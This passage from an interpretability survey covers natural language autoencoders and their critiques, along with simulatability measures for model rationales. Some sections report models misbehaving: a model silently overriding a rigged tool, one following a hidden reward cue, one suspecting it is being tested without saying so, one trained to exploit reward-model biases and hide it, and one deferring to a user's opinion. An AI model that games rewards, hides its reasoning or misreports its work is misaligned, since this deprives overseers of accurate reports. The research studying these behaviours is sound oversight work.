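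They decided that a vector and a sentence match when they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. If the speaker's situation is $x_a$, the listener's is $x_b$ and the message is $z$, Bayes' rule gives the listener's beliefs:

$$\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)\;\propto\;p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)$$

The researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs produced by the vector and those produced by each candidate sentence, and averaged it over the situations in which the messages are likely to occur. They took the sentence with the lowest average as the translation.

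| Position of the other car | After the vector | After "crossing now" | After "ok" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the junction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| In the junction | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Past the junction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The divergence is about 0.04 for "crossing now" and 0.54 for "ok", so the method picks "crossing now". A conventional translation system would pick the sentence people most often send in the same situations. That might well be "ok", which people could type almost anywhere and which tells the listener little.

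Accurate beliefs and useful behaviour can require different translations. Suppose a speaker has separate words for a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, while the listener has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small". "Many" is the more accurate translation for the hexagon, but it may lead the listener to pull the wrong lever. "Few" is false but reliably leads to the right action. Andreas and colleagues chose accuracy because they wanted people to understand the agents. They proved, for a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, that if the average divergence is at most $D$, the translation lowers the expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

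In the driving game, a model of a human listener had to pick the speaker's true situation from two options. It was right 57 percent of the time with these translations, 45 percent with conventional ones, 50 percent with random ones and 77 percent with messages that people had written. The method therefore recovered only a small part of what the vectors contained, although it also beat conventional and random translations in simpler games about colours and birds.

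Even a perfect translation of this kind would describe only the situation in which a car sends the vector, not what the vector makes the other car do.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An activation inside a language model is not a message to another agent, so it has no obvious listener whose beliefs researchers could compare. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a listener in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a network trained to compress its input into English text and then reconstruct the input from that text.

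The system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model, the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and outputs a vector. If $h$ is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between them:

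$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2\right]$$

The developers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2\right]}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to that average is 0.5. If the reconstructor outputs (0.92, 0.38) for the first and (0.38, 0.92) for the second, the squared error is about 0.15 in both cases, and the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.70. The developers' NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

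The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the original activation as the target. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning, with the negative squared error as its reward, so descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more probable. This training doesn't require anyone to decide what the activation means.

### Why the descriptions stay in English

The loss does not require readable text. If the verbalizer wrote "blue blue seven" for every activation from a recipe and the reconstructor learned this code, the error would fall just as it would for a sensible description. In some early runs that started from plain copies of the target model, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

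The developers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages of text off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would need to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the verbalizer's word probabilities close to what they were after the warm start. The verbalizer can still depart from ordinary English, but only where the gain in reconstruction outweighs the penalty.

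To look for hidden codes, the developers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly each time, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

The warm start and the penalty make the text readable, but they don't make it true. Claude's summaries are guesses about what a model might be processing, so the verbalizer first learns to produce plausible guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

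### Editing a description to change what the model does

Because the reconstructor turns any text into a vector, researchers can edit a description and test whether the edit affects the target model. They reconstruct both versions, take the difference $\Delta=\hat h_{\text{edited}}-\hat h_{\text{original}}$, and add it to the model's activation with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

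Researchers call this steering. In the developers' first example, Claude Opus 4.6 is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and writes a second line to complete the couplet, normally ending it with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

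The experiment shows that a direction derived from the description can change a word the model has not yet written. It is weaker evidence that the description correctly reported a plan. Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the vector may simply have made that word more likely, as the developers point out. Applying the same vector to unrhymed prose would help distinguish the two explanations. When the developers instead replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its ending. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

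In another case, testers rigged a calculation tool so that it returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The developers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it contributed more to the answer than the feature for the tool's result.

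The graph supports this account of where the number came from, but it does not establish why the model did not mention the discrepancy. Some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The developers take this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive, but the graph does not test either interpretation.

In the third case, the prompt contained a formula rewarding even numbers, followed by a request for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The developers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and used the resulting vector to steer the model at a single position in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector. The edit contained no odd number, so the vector could not have worked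 by promoting a word from the edit, as may have happened with "mouse".

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state influenced the choice, but not that this makes it the model's belief about its reward. It might instead have represented the instructions, or been a disposition towards a certain output, and either would respond to the same steering in the same way. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the developers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

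### Suspicions that the model does not write down

The developers' most important use of NLAs is to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. They took 50 positions from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the description of any position suggested this suspicion. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 it never wrote that it suspected anything. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

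Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so the developers changed conditions that should affect it. Steering the model towards or away from awareness moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. On 11 evaluations, rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld reply that these results show only that some state differs between tests and real use. A state that responded to artificial wording would pass the same checks, even if the model inferred nothing from that wording.

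Researchers who already know what they are looking for can use an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers to answer such questions and found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also confidently invented answers. When asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, one produced an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names. An oracle can use cues in the question to build a plausible answer. The verbalizer receives no question, so if it mentions testing, that is somewhat better evidence of the model's awareness than an oracle's answer.

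### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object mainly to the reconstruction score. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterises what the activation does. In their example, an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and its description includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words about apology may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

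The hospital robot could have the same problem. A description might read, "The floor ahead is shiny, and the network is steering around the visitors." The first half would let a reconstructor find the right activation even though the second half was false.

One possible reply is that a state's role can help to identify it. A state that leads to a rhyme with "rabbit" presumably differs from one that leads to "mouse", so an accurate description of the plan should improve the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can move the vector, but argue that a false description that moved it equally close to the original would earn the same reward in training. They are right about what training rewards, but they do not establish how often false descriptions succeed.

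The best evidence that NLAs can explain an action correctly comes from an audit. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. One such flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. An auditing agent with access to an NLA could ask for a recipe and find descriptions that linked the chocolate to "known reward model biases". This explanation was correct, because Anthropic had trained the model to act for that reason. Agents with an NLA could find this cause without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. However, the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the supposed flaws. It might have detected only the chocolate in the activation and supplied the explanation from that knowledge.

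The developers warn in their paper that a verbalizer can make inferences that go beyond the activation. They advise readers to look for recurring themes, treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less cautious and describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts".

Šekrst and Geld think the paper's advice is sound but hard to follow where it matters most. A researcher can check a planned rhyme by steering, but nobody knows the right answer when a deployed model may have a hidden goal. They propose that developers present explanatory claims separately from words that only identify the state, test a sample of those claims by intervention, and publish the error rate for claims that people can check. They would require more of this evidence when a wrong explanation could do more harm.

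### Changing one claim at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how well the reconstruction score detects false claims about the text the model was reading. They deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The pattern was too noisy to judge individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the reconstructions kept improving.

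Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. If a description mentions a trial in 1519, for example, the test changes the year to 1619 and reconstructs the activation again. Dingeto called a claim grounded if replacing it lowered the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold. On a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims were grounded, with a range of 1.6 to 4.2 percent depending on the threshold.

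This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7 or 8 percent. Dingeto also found that linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read one property from an activation, recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic. Many details may therefore be missing from the activation, in which case the verbalizer has to invent them.

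A grounded claim can also be false. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose contents were fully known, and in all five standard runs the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. For example, the verbalizer might always write "a red hat" when the story contained a dog, and the reconstructor would learn what this meant. With a separately trained reconstructor, which had not learned the code, the share of such claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent.

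In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether a description that identifies a state also describes it correctly. He reconstructed a vector from each of several descriptions and checked which came closest to the real activation, again using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The right description came closest in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2 percent of comparisons with a copy of itself in which one claim had been made false. The 60.2 percent figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95 percent interval, from 47 to 73 percent, includes chance.

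In one of these pairs, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The angles show why the NLA has trouble with such changes.

| Change to the description | Average increase in reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, every claim still true | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

Slightly rewording a description while keeping it true damaged the reconstruction more than making it false while changing almost none of its words. When an outside model rewrote the descriptions without changing their meaning, the typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent of the way towards another conversation's reconstruction, so a private code hidden in the wording does not explain the result.

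Both studies used one small open model, and the NLAs for Claude may do better. The false claims in these studies were also about the text, which is the easy part to check. Denamganaï notes that claims about what a model plans or intends remain untested.

### Training the model instead of the translator

If details are missing from the activation, a better verbalizer can't recover them. Dingeto's alternative, called RECAP, changes the target model. During training, small linear classifiers try to read chosen content from its activations, such as whether a given word occurred in the recent text. The model learns to predict the next word and to keep this content readable at the same time:

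$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}(\theta)+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}(\theta,\phi)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\phi$ for those of the classifiers, and $w$ for the importance of the second goal.

Dingeto applied this to Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 64 chosen words. The words named by a new verbalizer trained on the altered model were in the text 44 to 46 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for the unaltered model. Because more than half the words were still wrong, Dingeto recommends checking them with a separate probe. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent without RECAP. Any harm to next-word prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

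When an adversary inserted false words chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95 percent of the time, while the probe on the unaltered model fell to chance.

The benefit applies only to content that somebody chose in advance and a developer built into the model's training. RECAP also guarantees only that the activation contains the information. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed. A description could therefore name a word that is in the activation but has no effect on what the model does, just as a driving controller's attention map included objects that made no difference to the steering.

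### Readers who have only the transcript

An NLA takes a lot of compute to run, so it has to provide information that a person or a model could not get by reading the transcript. Denamganaï points out that it can do so only for claims the transcript does not settle. Anyone who reads the conversation can see whether it was about trademarks or copyright. He did not test how well a reader of the transcript would do on his pairs, but a score close to 100 percent would make the NLA's 60 percent look worse.

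*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence that the verbalizer does more than rewrite the text the model is reading. The experiment used three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each version, even though all three processed the same text, so some of the information must have come from the activations.

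In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. The model received either the text or an NLA's descriptions of four to eight of its own activations. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and for almost every phrasing the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. Its activations seem to contain information about a writer that the model cannot report when asked.

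The advantage depends on which model reads the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. An overseer with a strong model and a transcript may therefore learn little more from an NLA attached to a weak model. Oversight is harder when the model is as capable as its overseer, because no stronger reader is available.

### Longer training and questions about causes

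Bazzani and Mossing also tried to improve the NLA. Their verbalizer received activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions. For the last 50 rounds of training, another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The new version beat the original on most of their tests, and its checkable claims were substantially more accurate. Because hedged statements are seldom false, using the truth reward for longer made the descriptions vague.

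Their training curves are also evidence on Šekrst and Geld's objection. Over 12 runs, every test score rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving up to round 500.

One of their tests is a version of the hint test. The hint, a black square, marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen3-8B answered the last question wrongly, a judge tried to tell from the NLA's description alone whether the hint was the cause. Scores on this test did not improve after the first 100 rounds, and none of the changes to the NLA raised them.

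Bazzani and Mossing mention a related result by Adam Karvonen and colleagues. Several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than a reader with only the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. In that case, a description of the hospital robot's activation could correctly mention a shiny floor, but finding out whether the shine made the robot turn would still require laying the carpet and watching what it did.

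## Whether a reader can predict an agent from its rationales

Laying a carpet can show why the hospital robot turned left, but a nurse pushing a bed towards the same junction has no time for experiments and needs to know which way the robot will go. Researchers can measure how much a rationale helps with such predictions by giving it to a person or a model, asking what the agent will do, and comparing the answer with what the agent does.

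### Measuring the gain

Simulatability is the difference that the rationale makes to the reader's accuracy:

$$\text{gain}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose the nurse predicts the robot's turn at 50 junctions. Without rationales she is right 30 times, and with them 42 times. Her accuracy rises from 60 to 84 percent, a gain of 24 points. If she had been right 45 times without help, the best possible rationale could have added only 10 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

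$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For the nurse this is 0.24/0.40, or 60 percent. A negative value means that the rationales misled her.

Such a test can take two forms, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and the explanation, and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader also sees the output, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

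### Rationales that give the answer away

A weakness of forward simulation is that a rationale can reveal the action without explaining it. From "The robot turned left because left was better", a reader learns which way the robot turned but not why. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage and propose a correction for it in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

Hase and colleagues tested it on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and each pair comes with a human-written explanation. For the sentences "A man is playing the guitar" and "A man is asleep", the explanation might be that nobody can play the guitar while asleep. A reader who saw only this explanation would guess that the sentences contradict each other. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97 percent of the human explanations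 leak the answer in this way. A good explanation often makes the answer obvious, so they do not consider this a fault, but they wanted to know what else the explanations contribute.

The models under study were versions of T5, a sequence-to-sequence model that handles every task as text in and text out. Another T5 model played the reader. It predicted each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it was right from the explanation alone, the researchers classified the explanation as leaking ($k=1$), and otherwise as non-leaking ($k=0$). They then calculated the gain within each group and averaged the two:

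$$\mathrm{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbf 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbf 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\Big),\qquad \mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1)$$

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. In the formula, $x_i$ is the input, $\hat e_i$ the explanation and $\hat y_i$ the model's output. The indicator $\mathbf 1[\ldots]$ is 1 if the reader predicts the output correctly from the items after the bar and 0 otherwise, and $n_k$ is the number of explanations in the group. Here is an invented example with 100 explanations.

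| Group | Explanations | Right from the input alone | Right from both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 14 | 12 | −10 points |

Overall, the explanations raise the reader's correct predictions from 74 to 92, a gain of 18 points. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is only 7.5 because the explanations that don't give away the answer make the reader's predictions slightly worse.

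Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four model designs.

| Source of the explanation | Reader's accuracy with input and explanation | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36% | 4.31 |
| Model writes an explanation for each possible answer, then a second model picks an answer | 99.84% | 6.74 |
| One model answers, then explains its answer | 99.97% | 4.34 |
| Model writes an explanation, then a second model uses it to answer | 93.87% | 0.55 |
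| One model learns both tasks and explains without seeing its answer | 93.72% | −15.83 |

The reader's accuracy was at least 93 percent in every row, even for the last design, whose non-leaking explanations tended to mislead it. The best design did about as well as people, and its lead over them may be chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 2 to 11.

The designs in which a model was given an answer to explain did better than those in which it wrote the explanation without being given the answer. The explanation in the third row is a post hoc rationale, yet it helped the reader more than an explanation that a second model used to answer.

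### Changing the question

Another way to deal with leakage is to ask a question the rationale has not already answered. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. GPT-4 also said that pork belly is not hard to find there, although a reader of its explanation would expect the opposite answer.

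Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions related to each explanation. They kept the set $C^*$ of questions for which a reader could infer an answer, and measured precision, the share of inferences that matched the model's actual answer:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf 1\,[h(x')=o_{x'}]$$

Here $h(x')$ is the answer that the reader expects to the new question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the answer that the model gives. The second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity $\alpha$ between two questions in the set:

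$$\text{generality}=1-\mathbb E\,[\alpha(x',x'')]$$

Suppose the explanation about pork implies answers to three new questions. If GPT-4 gives two of those answers, the explanation's precision is 67 percent. If the three pairs of questions have similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the generality is 0.7. An explanation that mentioned only bacon would apply to a narrower range of questions, so its generality would be lower.

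On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 percent for GPT-4. Chains of thought were no more precise than explanations written after the answer. In a check that forced a model to defend answers it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 percent.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). The raters' plausibility judgments correlated with one another at 0.388, so random disagreement among them does not explain the result. The researchers conclude that training a model to write explanations people approve of may not make it easier to predict. The comparison was among four explanations of the same question, all from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and these may have been too similar for a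 strong correlation to appear.

A precision of 80 percent does not show how much an explanation helped, or whether it helped at all, because a reader without it might have guessed just as well. Most of this work also uses questions with two possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that when the output is a summary, a reader who knows that the model includes the key event can expect a summary about the 2024 Paris Olympics to mention the opening ceremony, but cannot predict the summary's wording.

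### Explanations from recent models

Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help predict the answers of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions drawn from real records, such as whether a patient with a given age, blood pressure and type of chest pain has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for another record that differed in at most two features, both with and without seeing the explanation. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions.

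The explanations made every model easier to predict, with a gain of 3.8 to 10.8 points and a normalised gain of 11 to 36.5 percent. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently at different times cannot be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain was 36 percent, but even a reader who knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached only an estimated 78 percent.

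Normalised gain varied widely by subject. It was 43 percent for questions about diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, and a reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the second one wrongly. GPT-5.2 answered each version only once, so the pair of answers could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Across the models, roughly 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five readers to a wrong prediction.

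These gains could arise because the explanations are generally sensible, even if they contain no special knowledge of the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
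| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was slightly better than an outsider's in every model family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know some things about themselves that an outside observer doesn't. But an outsider's explanation gave about nine tenths of the benefit. The outsider had no access to the model's internal state, so it could only have said why someone might give that answer.

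### When the behaviour is unexpected

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave readers a harder test, and the models' explanations of themselves did not help. Its method, CHIVE, starts with ordinary requests to a language model, most of them from real users. An investigator model reads 30 responses to each request and looks for odd behaviour. It then edits the request in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

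A user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. The original names apparently caused the mistakes, even though the code showed the arithmetic.

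The reader judges whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. An edit counts as a true case if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false case if it changed it by at most 15. The false cases are hard to rule out because the investigator thought those edits were worth testing.

Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to explain their own odd behaviour. Five reader models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the two models' behaviour no better with these explanations than with the transcript alone. The researchers then trained the two models on explanations that the investigator had supported with experiments. The new explanations helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones predict worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

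The tools that read activations did no better. Their output usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder explicitly named the cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Several differences might explain why these results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues. In the earlier study, a reader without the explanation saw only the model's answer, while Karvonen's readers always saw the full response, which may already contain much of what an explanation would add. Karvonen's strongest reader was also more capable and needed less help. The choice of behaviour may matter most. A sensible outsider can often guess why a model predicts that an older patient is more likely to have heart disease, but is less likely to guess that it misread a program because of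 two names. The remarks borrowed from Frogger players had the same limitation.

Results also differ on whether a model has privileged knowledge of itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about one of them, and the other model learned to predict the effects of edits just as well. This does not directly contradict the small advantage in the table, because their test used trained yes-or-no predictions and the table's result comes from untrained explanations.

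### Training models to be predictable

Developers can also use a reader's success as a training signal. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for chains of thought that let a second model, the reader, predict the first model's answer to a changed question. When the reader failed, the first model rewrote its chain of thought, and the researchers kept the new version if the reader then succeeded.

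The first test used hints planted in the question. One user described eating her husband's last doughnut, asked whether it was wrong, and added that she thought it was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and argued that the offence was minor. The training rewarded the model for admitting its deference. Afterwards it still deferred, but it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, that it would normally say so, and that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". A reader can now predict that the model would have answered differently if she had not given her opinion.

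The share of hint-driven answers that the reader recognised rose from 12 to 87 percent on SNLI, the set of sentence pairs that e-SNLI extends with explanations, with false alarms below 3 percent. Recognition barely improved for hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. For another model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, a score combining hits and false alarms rose from 34 to 72 percent for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 percent for hints against one.

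With more varied changes to the question and no planted hints, the reader's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, a reader who saw only the answers improved too, because training had made the model's answers more consistent. The gain on those sets therefore did not come from the reasoning. A model can become more predictable without its explanations improving, just as a robot arm can make its goal clearer by taking a different path.

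### People who predict

Most of the readers so far have been language models, because people are slow and expensive. When people take the test, explanations tend to help only a little. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on people who had to predict a classifier's output for text or for tables of data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. One method that helped was LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour near a single input with a simple formula, but it helped only with tables. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

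Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with written explanations from GPT-4, by then an old model. They told 28 volunteers that a robot had answered a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one, first without the explanation and then with it.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
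| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The study covered 700 follow-up questions, so the two-point gain amounts to about 14 more correct predictions, which could be chance. Confidence rose much more. Some of that rise may come from considering the question a second time, but it is also consistent with over-reliance, where people trust an explanation more than its usefulness justifies.

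The volunteers' comments show how this can happen. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the robot would also call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of explanations that are persuasive but don't indicate what the model will do next. Such explanations sometimes led people to abandon a correct guess. Explanations were most useful when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question. For example, one mentioned programmes that give free school lunches to eligible students, which helped a volunteer predict the robot's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch.

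Language models that took the same kind of test gained far more from explanations, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but on the narrower task of judging whether an explanation implied an answer. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with model readers may therefore be larger than a person would get.

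Hong and Roth's results are also a reason to be careful with physical robot studies that measure only people's confidence in their predictions. In *CoRI* (2025), 16 people each completed 18 trials with a robot that announced its intentions in generated sentences, announced them from a script, or made no announcement. They then rated statements such as "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action". Such ratings can rise even if people's predictions do not improve.

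*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) measures prediction separately from confidence and trust. Each participant watches ten short videos of a robot moving among people and chooses what it will do next from a list that includes turning, stopping and letting a pedestrian go first. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) tests whether explanations help viewers infer a robot's behaviour by pausing a video just before the robot intervenes in an interaction between two people. Two of the four clips come with one kind of explanation and two with another. This can show which kind is more useful, but measuring the gain from having an explanation would also require clips without one.

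### False reasons that help and true ones that do not

A rationale can improve predictions even if it gives the wrong cause. Suppose the hospital's cleaners polish a corridor just before visiting time, so that shiny floors and crowds usually go together. The robot still avoids only the shine, but the reason shown on its screen is always the crowd. A nurse who believes this reason expects the robot to turn left when the right-hand corridor is crowded, and right when that corridor is empty.

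| Right-hand corridor | Trips, of 100 | Robot turns | Nurse expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny and crowded | 45 | left | left |
| Dull and empty | 45 | right | right |
| Shiny and empty | 5 | left | right |
| Dull and crowded | 5 | right | left |

She predicts 90 out of 100 trips correctly. Without a rationale, and with no idea what the robot responds to, she would get about half right, so the false rationale improves her accuracy by about 40 percentage points. But once the hospital moves the cleaning to the night, the floor shines all day, and she is wrong whenever the corridor is empty.

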